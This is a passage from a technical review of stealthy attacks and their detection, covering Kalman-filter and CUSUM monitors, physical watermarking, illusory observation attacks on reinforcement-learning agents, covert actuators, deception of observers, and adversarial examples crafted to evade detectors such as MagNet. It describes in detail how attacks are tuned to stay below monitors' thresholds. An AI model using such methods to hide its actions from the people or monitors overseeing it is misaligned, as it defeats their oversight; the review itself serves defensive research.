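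| 0.056 (best one step later) | 0.67 | 0.299 | 0.267 | 0.123 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| −0.05 | 1.97 | 0.168 | 0.185 | 0.672 |

With the Kalman gain, only 27% of the bias remains in the residual once the filter has settled. With a gain of zero, the filter uses only its model, so the whole bias remains. A negative gain pushes the estimate away from the false readings, which enlarges the bias in the residual.

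In this example the steady-state problem has no best solution, because the final KL divergence grows without limit as the gain approaches −0.1, where the filter becomes unstable. The filter also takes longer to settle as the gain nears that value, so a defender has to consider how soon the evidence will appear as well as how much there will eventually be. Dong and Teixeira suggest maximising a weighted sum of the one-step and steady-state divergences.

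The gain changes only how much evidence a single residual contains. The whole record of residuals has the same divergence as the measurements, whatever the gain. When a filter is close to instability, a single residual carries a stronger signal because the filter has accumulated evidence from many earlier readings.

For systems with many states, the exact problem is hard to solve because both Φ and Σ depend on the gain. Dong and Teixeira replace it with simpler problems whose solutions guarantee a lower bound on the KL divergence. Their algorithms improve one group of variables while holding the others fixed, then switch. This procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best overall.

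### A simulated six-room building

Dong and Teixeira tested their designs on a simulated building with six rooms, four of them air-conditioned. Each of five sensors measured the average temperature of two rooms joined by a vent. The monitor raised an alarm when the squared residual, weighted by Σ⁻¹, exceeded a threshold set to give a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. For a given number of sensors, the chance that a bias triggers this alarm depends only on the KL divergence it causes.

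In one test, the attacker controlled three sensors and tried to increase the steady-state error of a Kalman filter. A monitor based on that filter raised an alarm at the start of the bias with the lowest KL divergence at onset, but the alarm score soon fell below the threshold and stayed there. A random bias with the same effect kept the score above the threshold. The one-step and steady-state designs each kept their scores above the threshold even under the bias hardest for that design to detect.

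Dong and Teixeira also simulated an attacker who introduced the bias gradually, closing 1% of the remaining gap to its final value at each step. The gradual start reduces the KL divergence at onset by a factor of 10,000 but does not change the best gain for onset or steady state. The next table shows the average detection delay in samples, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Error in the defender's model | Kalman filter | One-step design | Steady-state design |
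|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.7 (0.50%) | 29.2 (0.50%) | 25.0 (0.50%) |
| 15% | 42.2 (0.60%) | 28.1 (0.85%) | 23.8 (1.32%) |
| 20% | 39.0 (4.02%) | 25.4 (6.00%) | 20.9 (8.00%) |

With an accurate model, the steady-state design cut the delay by 43%. It also detected the attack sooner than a neural network trained on normal data and two other established methods. But its false-alarm rate rose fastest as the model became less accurate, probably because a filter that follows the measurements less closely relies more on its model. The delays in the bottom row are shorter because the residuals fluctuated more and triggered more alarms of every kind, so they are not an improvement.

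Dong and Teixeira do not report how much their designs worsen ordinary state estimates. The Kalman filter has the smallest estimation error, so any other gain increases the error. In the one-sensor example, the best gain for one step after onset increases the error variance by about half. The defender can keep the worse estimates out of the controller by running two filters, one for control and one for detection. The simulated building had a separate filter for control.

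### Tests that accumulate evidence

An alternative to redesigning the filter is to combine the evidence from successive residuals explicitly. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score

g_k = max(0, g_{k−1} + log-likelihood ratio of the new observation),

where the ratio compares attack with normal operation. The ratio's logarithm is negative on average when there is no attack, so the score stays near zero. Resetting negative scores to zero prevents a long period of normal operation from offsetting later evidence of an attack. During an attack, the score rises on average by the KL divergence D(attacked‖baseline) per step.

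Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking*, set the alarm threshold at log N, where N is the required average time between false alarms. For large N, the average delay in the worst case is then about

log N / D(attacked‖baseline),

and no other test with the same limit on false alarms does better. False alarms are therefore cheap to reduce when the divergence is large and expensive when it is small. Making them ten times rarer adds 2.3/D steps to the delay.

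In the one-sensor example, a bias of 2 shifts the Kalman filter's settled residuals by 0.45 standard deviations and adds 0.1 nats of evidence per step. If the defender accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps, a CUSUM test designed for this bias takes about 90 steps to detect it. An alarm that checks the size of one residual at a time takes about 3,400. (Both figures leave out the extra evidence just after onset.)

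The CUSUM test has to assume a particular attack. If it expects a shift of m standard deviations and the actual shift is s, the score changes on average by m(s − m/2) per step. When s is less than half of m, this change is negative, so the test favours normal operation even during an attack. An attacker who knows m can exploit this by keeping the shift below m/2. The defender can run ten tests at once, each assuming a different shift, and raise each threshold by log 10, or 2.3 nats, to preserve the guarantee on false alarms.

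### Watermarking the control signal

Collecting more data does not help a monitor detect a strictly stealthy attack, because the attack does not change the statistics of the readings. Suppose a controller measures deviations exactly and cancels each one in full, so that every new deviation is independent noise with variance 1. An attacker can replace the readings with independent random numbers from the same distribution without changing the statistics that the monitor checks. The controller then responds to the false readings and leaves the real deviations uncorrected, so an unstable system drifts out of control.

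A physical watermark is a small random signal that the defender secretly adds to the control commands. Genuine readings respond to it, but the attacker's false readings do not. In the example, a watermark of variance 0.04 produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per step, and a CUSUM test set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 steps detects the attack in about 460 steps. The watermark also increases the variance of the real deviations by 4%, whether or not there is an attack. Doubling the watermark's variance halves the detection delay but raises that increase to 8%.

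Naha and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the system's equations, the noise distribution and the controller. The attacker may also know the watermark's distribution, but not the values the defender has drawn from it. They proved that the additional control cost is proportional to the watermark's variance. They also found that the attacker can reduce the divergence by adjusting the strength of the false readings, and that the best strength does not depend on the watermark if the monitor uses an optimal CUSUM test.

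For a given increase in control cost, the most effective watermark puts all its power into a single combination of the control inputs. In one simulated system, this achieved the same theoretical delay as equal watermarks on all inputs at about 77% less additional cost. Testing the residuals together with the known watermark values, rather than the residuals alone, saved about 39%. (The paper gives these savings as 336% and 64%, because it divides by the smaller cost.)

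A constant watermark is wasteful if attacks are rare. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) proposed a monitor that updates the probability that an attack has begun. It adds the watermark to the next command when this probability is above a low threshold, and raises an alarm when it is above a high one. In a simulated unstable system, this reduced the additional control cost by about 99% compared with a constant watermark of the same strength, but increased the average detection delay by about 35% at the same false-alarm rate.

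The scheme can also work against an attacker whose false readings look genuine when there is no watermark. The monitor's model allows an attack to begin at any step, so the estimated probability of an attack rises over time unless there is evidence against one. If the assumed chance is one in a thousand per step and the readings are uninformative, the estimate rises from zero to 10% in about 105 steps. A threshold of 10% would then trigger the watermark, which can provide evidence of whether the readings are false.

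Naha and colleagues compared their method with a watermark that the defender adds at regular intervals. For the same control cost, their method detected attacks sooner, because it used the watermark about 50 times as often during an attack as before it. However, the monitor needs to know the statistics of the attacker's false readings. They suggest estimating these from the data, but in preliminary tests this required more watermarking.

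A watermark protects only against attackers who cannot read the commands. An attacker who can read both the commands and the reported measurements can calculate the watermark and add the expected response to the false readings. A watermark also does not help reveal the constant biases that Dong and Teixeira studied, because biased readings still contain the genuine response to the watermark.

### Changing the system and securing sensors

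A moving-target defence changes the system's parameters so that an attacker's model is no longer accurate. Changing the sensor's weighting in the machine with unstable zero dynamics was one example. Dong and Teixeira classify both this defence and watermarking as active detection because they disturb the system to make attacks visible.

The controller that cancels every deviation can also be made a moving target if it secretly leaves either 20% or −20% of each reported deviation uncorrected, choosing between them at random at every step. Each genuine reading then depends on the previous one in a way that the attacker cannot predict. Independent false readings produce about 0.02 nats of evidence per step, and the variance of genuine deviations rises by 4.2%. The defence is therefore about as effective as the watermark of variance 0.04 and adds about as much variance. An attacker who can read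 the commands can defeat this defence too, by working out which fraction the controller used.

Securing a sensor prevents an attacker from altering its readings, and encryption can also prevent the attacker from reading them. In the two-sensor example, the least detectable attack has a KL divergence of 0.113 nats. Securing sensor 1 leaves the attacker with only sensor 2 and raises the minimum divergence to 0.195 nats. Securing sensor 2 instead raises it to 0.781 nats, nearly seven times the minimum with neither sensor secured. A defender with the budget to secure only one sensor should therefore choose sensor 2.

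This protection does not disturb the controlled process, but the defender has to pay for and maintain secure equipment at each sensor. The monitor should also account for which sensors are secure. In Dong and Teixeira's simulation, KL divergences were smaller with a steady-state filter designed for an attacker who could alter every sensor than with one designed for the three sensors actually at risk.

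### Deception by the defender

The same mathematics applies when the defender wants to mislead someone who is watching the system. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, studied a moving agent whose observer tries to infer its intentions. The agent minimises

cost of its main task − λ · expected log-likelihood ratio,

where the ratio compares a chosen pattern of deceptive movements with ordinary behaviour. Here λ rewards deception instead of penalising detectability, so the agent stays hidden by keeping λ small.

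The observer uses a sequential probability ratio test, which collects data until the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis. To keep both error rates at or below 1%, the test declares deception when the likelihood ratio reaches 99 and rules it out when the ratio falls to 1/99. In a 20-step simulation with λ = 0.04, the ratio had less than a 2% chance of exceeding 99 at each step. This λ is 8% of the largest value for which the researchers guarantee that a solution exists. Their proven upper bound on the detection probability was much looser, at 90%.

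Kim and colleagues describe the observer as knowing the agent's deception strategy, but the observer tests for the full deceptive pattern while the agent uses a weaker version. This gives the agent the same advantage as an attacker who keeps the shift below half the size that a CUSUM test is designed to detect. Suppose the full pattern would shift each observation by one standard deviation of the noise, but the agent shifts it by only a tenth of that. The observer's log-likelihood ratio then falls by an average of 0.4 nats per step, which favours the hypothesis of no deception. With a test designed for the weaker shift, the ratio would rise by an average of 0.005 nats per step, and the observer would detect the deception if it continued for long enough.

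## Reinforcement-learning agents: false observations that look normal

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which action to take after each observation to maximize its reward. An attacker who falsifies the observations can therefore steer the agent's actions. The monitors in the previous section relied on equations for the system, but a trained agent may have no such equations and may have to detect an attack using only its history of observations and actions.

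Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack ε-illusory if it minimises the agent's expected reward while keeping the divergence D(baseline‖attacked) between histories at or below ε. The direction of the divergence follows Cachin's definition of a hidden message. A perfect illusory attack has a divergence of zero, so it is strictly stealthy. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the agent works out its reward from its observations, so false observations also produce false rewards.

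### The one-step example

In the two-state example from the first section, an attacker who always lies swaps the frequencies of the two reports. The divergence is then (1/3) ln ½ + (2/3) ln 2, or about 0.231 nats. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that it levels off at about 0.11. Half of 0.231 is 0.116, so their program may have averaged the two terms rather than adding them.

If the attacker always lies in state 1 but lies in state 2 only with probability q, the expected reward is (1 − q)/3. Setting q = ½ gives the undetectable attack described earlier, with a reward of 1/6. Raising q a little above ½ produces a divergence of about (q − ½)², so an attacker with a divergence budget of ε can lower the reward to about 1/6 − √ε/3. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the reward falls only from 0.17 to 0.13. Most of the possible damage in this example therefore requires no divergence, whereas a radio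 sender in Gaussian noise cannot send any signal without causing some divergence.

### Divergence between whole histories

In longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used symmetry to build perfect attacks. The attacker first shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting state, which is equally likely. It then uses a simulator to calculate what the agent's actions would lead to from that false start, and shows the agent the results. The agent observes an ordinary episode while its actions affect a different, real one. Khazraei and Pajic's attack on vehicles also showed the controller a fictitious copy, but the copy's starting state was slightly improbable, which left a small divergence.

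If there is no such symmetry, the attacker has to learn what to report. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a second agent to do this, using the adjustable penalty on divergence described in the first section.

This divergence is hard to estimate because many sequences of true states could have led to the same false history. To find the history's probability under attack, the attacker has to sum over all of these sequences. A computer can do this step by step for a few discrete states, but not exactly for the 17 continuous variables in the largest environment that Franzmeyer and colleagues tested. Learning the probabilities from samples is also impractical. By a standard formula they cite, halving the error of a density estimate takes about 38 times as much data with 17 variables, and about 12 trillion times as much for a sequence of ten such observations.

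They therefore proposed an estimate whose average is an upper bound on the divergence. It replaces the logarithm of an average over true states with the average of the logarithms. The bound can be very loose. In the one-step example, the perfect attack never reports state 1 when state 1 is true, so one of the logarithms is minus infinity and the estimated divergence is infinite, although the true divergence is zero.

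The implementation used a simpler penalty, the squared distance between each false observation and the simulator's prediction from the previous false observation, averaged over the last 50 steps. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, this distance would be proportional to KL divergence. But the simulated physics is deterministic after a random start, so an agent with an exact copy of the simulator could detect any departure from its predictions. The researchers also adjusted the budget to the sensitivity of the detector they were testing, so their results for learned attacks show only that the attacks evaded that detector.

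### Results in four simulated environments

The experiments, published in 2022 and revised in 2024, used four standard simulations: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum, and moving a one-legged robot (Hopper) and a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah). The detector learned to predict normal episodes. A CUSUM rule summed its anomaly scores, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 3% of episodes.

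The table compares an older attack, which limits only the size of each change, with a learned illusory attack under the same size limit and a perfect illusory attack under a looser limit. Each cell gives the agent's average reward, with the detection rate in brackets.

| Environment | No attack | Older attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
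| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The older attack did the most damage in every environment, but the detector caught it almost every time. The illusory attacks raised alarms about as often as normal operation, or less often. Perfect concealment weakened the attack only a little in CartPole but a great deal in Hopper, where the agent kept 71% of its usual reward.

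The lack of alarms in the HalfCheetah row is itself a sign of an attack. A detector with a 3.1% false-alarm rate would raise about six alarms in 200 normal episodes, and the chance of it raising none is 0.2%. A defender who pooled episodes could notice that there were too few alarms, just as a lower limit on residuals can expose some attacks on vehicles and grids.

### Ten human observers

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students short videos of CartPole and the pendulum. The students, who had not been told about attacks, first watched a normal episode of each system. They then judged whether the system in each of 42 further clips was the same as in the normal episode.

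Participants marked as different 34% of normal clips, 32% of clips under an illusory attack, and more than 80% of clips under two older attacks. (These percentages fit answers from nine people, not ten.) The large gap between normal clips and the older attacks is good evidence that people can notice those attacks in these two simulations.

The study cannot show that the illusory attacks are undetectable to people. Even if every judgement were independent, the results would be consistent with an illusory attack changing the chance that a clip arouses suspicion by anywhere from −14 to +11 percentage points. Judgements by the same person, or of the same clip, are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long, and an engineer who knows the system and can watch it for an hour might be much better at spotting the attacks.

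### Altered actions and true observations

An attacker can also change the agent's actions instead of its observations. In *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs*, Santi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a controller that relies on an actuator to carry out its commands. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) A compromised actuator may take a different action from the one ordered. The controller sees every true state but learns its average reward only at the end.

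Suppose in some state, actions A, B and C lead to state X with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and otherwise to state Y. Their rewards are 5, 4 and 1. If the controller orders B, the actuator can instead carry out A or C with equal probability. State X still follows half the time, but the average reward falls from 4 to 3. If the controller orders A, the actuator can't substitute other actions without changing how often X follows, because no mixture of B and C leads to X 80% of the time.

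Santi and colleagues proved that, over an unlimited record, a fixed pattern of deviation is perfectly hidden if it leaves all the transition probabilities between states unchanged. If it changes any of them, the controller is certain to detect it eventually, because the observed frequencies converge to the altered probabilities. A deviation can be hidden only if the actions' next-state probabilities are linearly dependent, meaning that some action's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. This is always true when there are more actions than possible next states. Linear dependence is not sufficient, as the order for A shows.

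With a finite record, the actuator can risk small changes to the transition probabilities. The evidence per step is the KL divergence between the normal and altered probabilities, averaged over the states the system visits. Suppose the actuator lowers one transition probability from 0.8 to 0.7 in a state that the system normally occupies half the time. Once the record is long, the smallest achievable probability of missing the attack halves for about every 54 additional steps.

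The controller can do better if it compares the states with its own commands, which Santi and colleagues' detector does not use. If it orders A or C at random and the actuator always carries out B, state X still follows half the time overall, as it should. But X now follows half of the orders for A and half of the orders for C, instead of 80% and 20%. Each visit adds 0.22 nats of evidence on average. The random commands work like a watermark, but they provide no protection when the controller orders B and the actuator picks A or C by coin toss instead.

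An agent's policy is its rule for selecting actions. Santi and colleagues also note that the policy with the highest reward may have much worse policies close to it, which a covert actuator could use instead. They conclude that a slightly less rewarding policy may be safer if the policies near it do less harm.

The deviating party may also be an agent with its own preferences. In *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), a supervisor wants a surveillance drone to fly fast, but its operator wants to save the battery. The operator minimises their own cost while limiting the KL divergence from the supervisor's policy. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, that work's bound implies that the supervisor's false-alarm and missed-detection rates add up to at least 0.45. Pinsker's inequality gives a stronger lower bound of 0.78.

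### Attackers who have to learn the environment

The perfect illusory attack needs an exact simulator. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who instead learns a model by watching the system, then uses it to generate false states to feed the agent. The agent has no model of the system, only learned estimates Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

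These estimates are enough for a test. If V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, then

Q(s, a) − reward − γV(s′)

should average roughly zero for every state and action. An error in the attacker's model can shift this average. If the agent's estimates are accurate to within e, the average stays within (1 + γ)e when there is no attack. Detection without false alarms is guaranteed in the long run if the attacker's model error shifts every average by more than 2(1 + γ)e. The agent must therefore know the values in its environment better than the attacker knows the dynamics. The test cannot detect a model that gets the probabilities wrong but the expected values right.

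Each side's error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of its training time, so the agent's training time has to grow in proportion to the attacker's. Rani and Franceschetti confirmed this in a simulated 11-state random walk, where a straight line separated the training times that led to detection from those that did not. Their formula also multiplies the agent's training time by (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is 9 at the γ of 0.4 in their simulation and about 4 million at 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning.

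An attacker who is active only a tenth of the time shifts the averages a tenth as far. The agent then needs estimates ten times as accurate to keep the guarantee, and getting them takes about 100 times as much training.

### False images

Franzmeyer and colleagues' agents received short lists of numbers, but many agents receive camera images. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks do not scale to images. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a plausible next frame that leads the agent to a bad action. One version continues the true history but changes a detail, such as removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other continues the false history the agent has already seen, for instance with a frame in which the agent's car has already passed the crossing.

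SHIFT was tested on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, in which an undefended agent scored 34 without an attack. Against an agent that used a diffusion model to clean up its observations, earlier attacks left scores of about 27 or more. The first version of SHIFT reduced the score to 22 and the second to 11. The false frames scored as realistic on an anomaly detector and changed smoothly from one to the next. However, these checks cover only single frames and neighbouring pairs, so they do not limit the divergence between whole histories.

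Other recent work also uses "stealth" in a weaker sense. *CIVA* (2026) includes an image version of the illusory attack that penalises the distance between each false frame and a predicted clean one. Small deviations in the same direction could pass this check and still add up to strong evidence of an attack. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) hide an attack by disturbing only the parts of an observation that matter most. For example, a wheeled robot ran into hazards when the disturbance was concentrated on what lay in front of it, but still reached its goal when the same disturbance was spread evenly. Neither approach guarantees that a monitor with a good model of normal histories would miss the attack.

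### Better models of normal sequences

One defence is to give the agent such a model. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) proposes keeping the model an agent used in training, which developers usually discard, and comparing its predictions with what happens next. The paper tests this in simulation and in the real world.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor of this kind under attack. The target, LeWorldModel, converts camera images into lists of numbers, predicts how these will change, and chooses actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. The monitor measures "surprise", the gap between the predicted and actual numbers. In a block-pushing task, the attackers altered images so that the system placed the block in the wrong position, changing each pixel by at most 2, 4 or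 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| What the attackers altered | Attacked clips detected, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| A single camera frame | 100% |
| Every camera frame, consistently | 44–59% |
| The goal image | The monitor does not check it |

A single false frame conflicts with the true frames around it, but consistent false frames mostly match each other. The attackers had not designed these frames to evade the monitor, so an adaptive attacker might evade it more effectively. Altering the goal image by at most 4 levels cut the success rate from 87% to 32%, while random noise of twice that size had no effect. The monitor cannot detect this attack because the system never predicts the goal.

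A better sequence model makes a convincing history harder to forge, and it should help against learned attacks that depart from the true dynamics. It cannot help against a perfect illusory attack, because the histories in such an attack have exactly the same distribution as normal ones.

### Secured observations and fallback actions

Secured observations can expose even a perfect attack. Sun and colleagues note that a single true state is enough to reveal an imagined history that has drifted far from reality. In the one-step example, where two reports in three are false, a secured check exposes the attack with probability 2/3, and three checks all miss it with probability 1/27. Even an agent that verifies only one episode in 100 would detect the attack after about 150 episodes on average, provided the attacker cannot predict which ones it will check. A goal image is even easier to protect,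 because it stays fixed and an operator can authenticate it once before the run.

Anand and colleagues review a multiplicative watermark, which can help secure the channel when an attacker can alter both commands and measurements. One filter changes the measurements before they cross the network, and another restores them on arrival. If an attacker who does not know the filters inserts readings, the second filter distorts them. The watermark protects only the network, so it fails if the attacker controls the sensor itself.

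Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that an agent can switch to a fallback after an alarm, such as shutting down or calling for help. They scored any episode in which the attack was detected as having no damage, which overstates the benefit of detection if the harm comes before the alarm. A fallback also helps little against an attack that sets off alarms no more often than normal operation does.

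An agent can instead rely less on observations that an attacker could falsify. The rewards in the one-step example imply that always choosing the action suited to state 1, whatever the report, earns 2/3. Trusting the reports earns 1 when they are true and 1/6 under a perfect attack. If the agent has to choose one rule in advance, ignoring the reports earns more on average when the probability of such an attack is above 40%. Below that, trusting them earns more, even though the agent cannot tell when they are false.

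## Image and malware classifiers: divergence tests and attackers who know them

A reinforcement-learning agent can check each observation against earlier ones, but a classifier that labels unrelated photographs or files cannot. Attackers can make a classifier mislabel an input by changing it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. An attacker who knows the classifier typically finds one by calculating the gradient, which shows how each pixel or feature affects the classifier's error, and changing the input in many small steps to increase that error.

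Defenders have tried two kinds of monitor. One scores each input separately and rejects it if the score is too high. The other compares a batch of recent inputs with a batch of normal ones and raises an alarm if their distributions differ.

### MagNet: comparing an image with its reconstruction

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to score single images. It first passes each image through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images reproduces them closely but tends to alter adversarial ones. The classifier should therefore give nearly the same output for a normal image before and after reconstruction, but different outputs for an adversarial one. MagNet flags an image if the JSD between the two outputs exceeds a threshold.

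This JSD is only an alarm score, so a low value does not rule out detection by another monitor.

The score needs an adjustment to work. A classifier first calculates a number for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits l into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = e^(l_i/T) / Σ_j e^(l_j/T).

The temperature T is normally 1. Meng and Chen found that when one logit is much larger than the others, both outputs give that class a probability of almost 1, so the JSD is tiny even if the logits have changed a lot. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities out. The table shows this for two invented images and three classes.

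| Image | Logits before | Logits after | JSD at T = 1 (bits) | JSD at T = 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, hard to classify | 8, 6, 0 | 7.5, 6, 0 | 0.0057 | 0.0001 |
| Adversarial, confidently misclassified | 30, 10, 0 | 18, 10, 0 | 0.0002 | 0.047 |

At T = 1, the normal image has the higher score, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also reject the normal image. At T = 10, a threshold of 0.01 separates them.

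Meng and Chen tested MagNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used two JSD detectors because a temperature of 10 worked better against attacks that made the classifier only slightly confident in the wrong class, while a temperature of 40 worked better against attacks that made it very confident. They set each JSD threshold to reject at most 1% of normal validation images. A third detector rejected images that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. The classifier then received the reconstructed versions of the images that passed, with many small alterations removed.

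The next table shows the share of altered images that the system either rejected or classified correctly. The attackers knew the classifier but not MagNet.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Without MagNet | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step, larger size | 40.5% | 100% |
| Repeated gradient steps, smaller total length | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Search for the nearest wrong class (DeepFool) | 4.5% | 93.4% |
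| Carlini–Wagner, smallest total length | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest altered pixels | 0% | 77.5% |

MagNet also reduced accuracy on normal images from 90.6% to 86.8%. On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, Meng and Chen left out the JSD detectors, and MagNet still handled over 99% of altered images correctly for nine of ten attacks.

### Attackers who include the score

An attacker who knows the autoencoder can treat it and the classifier as one larger classifier and attack the combination. When Meng and Chen tried this with the detectors removed, accuracy on the altered images fell to almost zero.

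MagNet picks at random from eight autoencoders, so attackers can't know which one it will use. The autoencoders were trained with a penalty for resembling one another. When images had been altered to defeat one autoencoder and MagNet used another, it classified over 90% of them correctly. An attacker who has to guess picks the right autoencoder one time in eight, so average accuracy was about 81%.

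Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that an attacker does not have to guess. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a single altered image x′ that would defeat all of them, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier loss) + d · Σ_j max(score_j − τ_j, 0).

The first term keeps the image close to the original x, and the second is positive until the classifier chooses the attacker's class. The third sums the amounts by which detector scores exceed their thresholds τ. It is zero once every score is below its threshold, so the attacker gains nothing by making the image look more normal than that. Carlini and Wagner used stricter thresholds than the defender did, to allow for differences between their autoencoders and the defender's.

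The altered images then defeated the defender's autoencoders, which the attackers had never used, in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average length of the change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as in Meng and Chen's experiments, a change of 0.45 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each color value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

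Geometry explains why including a detector's score in the attack's objective can weaken the attack so little. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's error and h the gradient of the detector's score. To a first approximation, a small change δ raises the error by g·δ and the score by h·δ, so the score stays the same if δ is perpendicular to h. The best such δ points along g with its component along h removed, and its effect is sin θ times that of an unrestricted change of the same length, where θ is the angle between g and h. If cos θ is 0.6, sin θ is 0.8, and the attacker needs a change 25% longer for the same effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change can be perpendicular to the gradients of even a few dozen detectors and still have nearly all of those dimensions available.

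The attacker needs a usable gradient for this, and some defences work by obscuring it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients, and that researchers bypassed all seven. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already broken ten detection methods by choosing a suitable loss function for each. They concluded that the statistical properties those methods tested for are not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

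### Single-input detection in 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to recover the correct label of images altered to mislead both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the class the classifier chose. They compared this detector with four older kinds of score, based on the classifier's confidence or internal activity, and aimed each attack at the detector under test. All detectors had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

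| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older scores, limit on each pixel | 98–100% missed | 97–99% missed | 99.7–100% missed |
| Verifier, limit on each pixel | 57% missed | 57% missed | 51% missed |
| Verifier, limit on total length | 96% missed | 95% missed | 38% missed |

The verifier improves on the older scores but still misses about half of the attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the kind it trained on. Nearly all of the improvement comes from training against the detector's weaknesses. Without that training, the verifier missed 99.8% of attacks in a test on CIFAR-10. These miss rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, since a longer or better search might find more images that pass.

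The older scores failed on CIFAR-10 because they rated altered images as far too normal. They scored an altered image as more suspicious than a normal one at most 3% of the time. A lower limit on the score would catch these attacks, as it could for some attacks on vehicles and grids. An attacker who knew both the upper and lower limits could stop altering the image when its score was between them.

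Other current work also tests detectors against adaptive attackers. *GeoDetect* (2026) tests its detector for models that link images and text against attackers who subtract a multiple of the detector's score from their objective. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) detects suspicious sequences of queries, because attackers who cannot see inside a model often have to try many similar inputs. An adaptive attack still produced adversarial examples, but only by adding substantial noise. This defence offers little protection against an attacker who can prepare the image on a private copy of the model and submit it once.

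*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no existing defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. According to the paper, adversarial training still works in tests but scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one kind of attack to another.

### Robust detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are closely related problems. A detector is robust at distance ε for an image if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Tramèr turned such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2.

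The classifier runs the detector on its input and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2. The search will always find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the classifier's answer must be correct. The same argument shows in coding theory that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

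Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier would give a different label to any image within ε/2 of it.

Tramèr used this result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors, and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One paper, for example, claimed that its CIFAR-10 detector handled 75% of images correctly under changes of length up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes of up to 1.45, but the best known figure was 30%. Another paper claimed that its detector resisted changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance to the nearest digit of a different class. At that distance, an attacker can often substitute a genuine image of another digit. Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

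The verifier's results pass this check. They imply, by the bound Tramèr applied to other detectors, that the system correctly handles at least 30% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel can change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison already correctly handled about 79% with changes of up to 4 levels, so the claim doesn't require a breakthrough.

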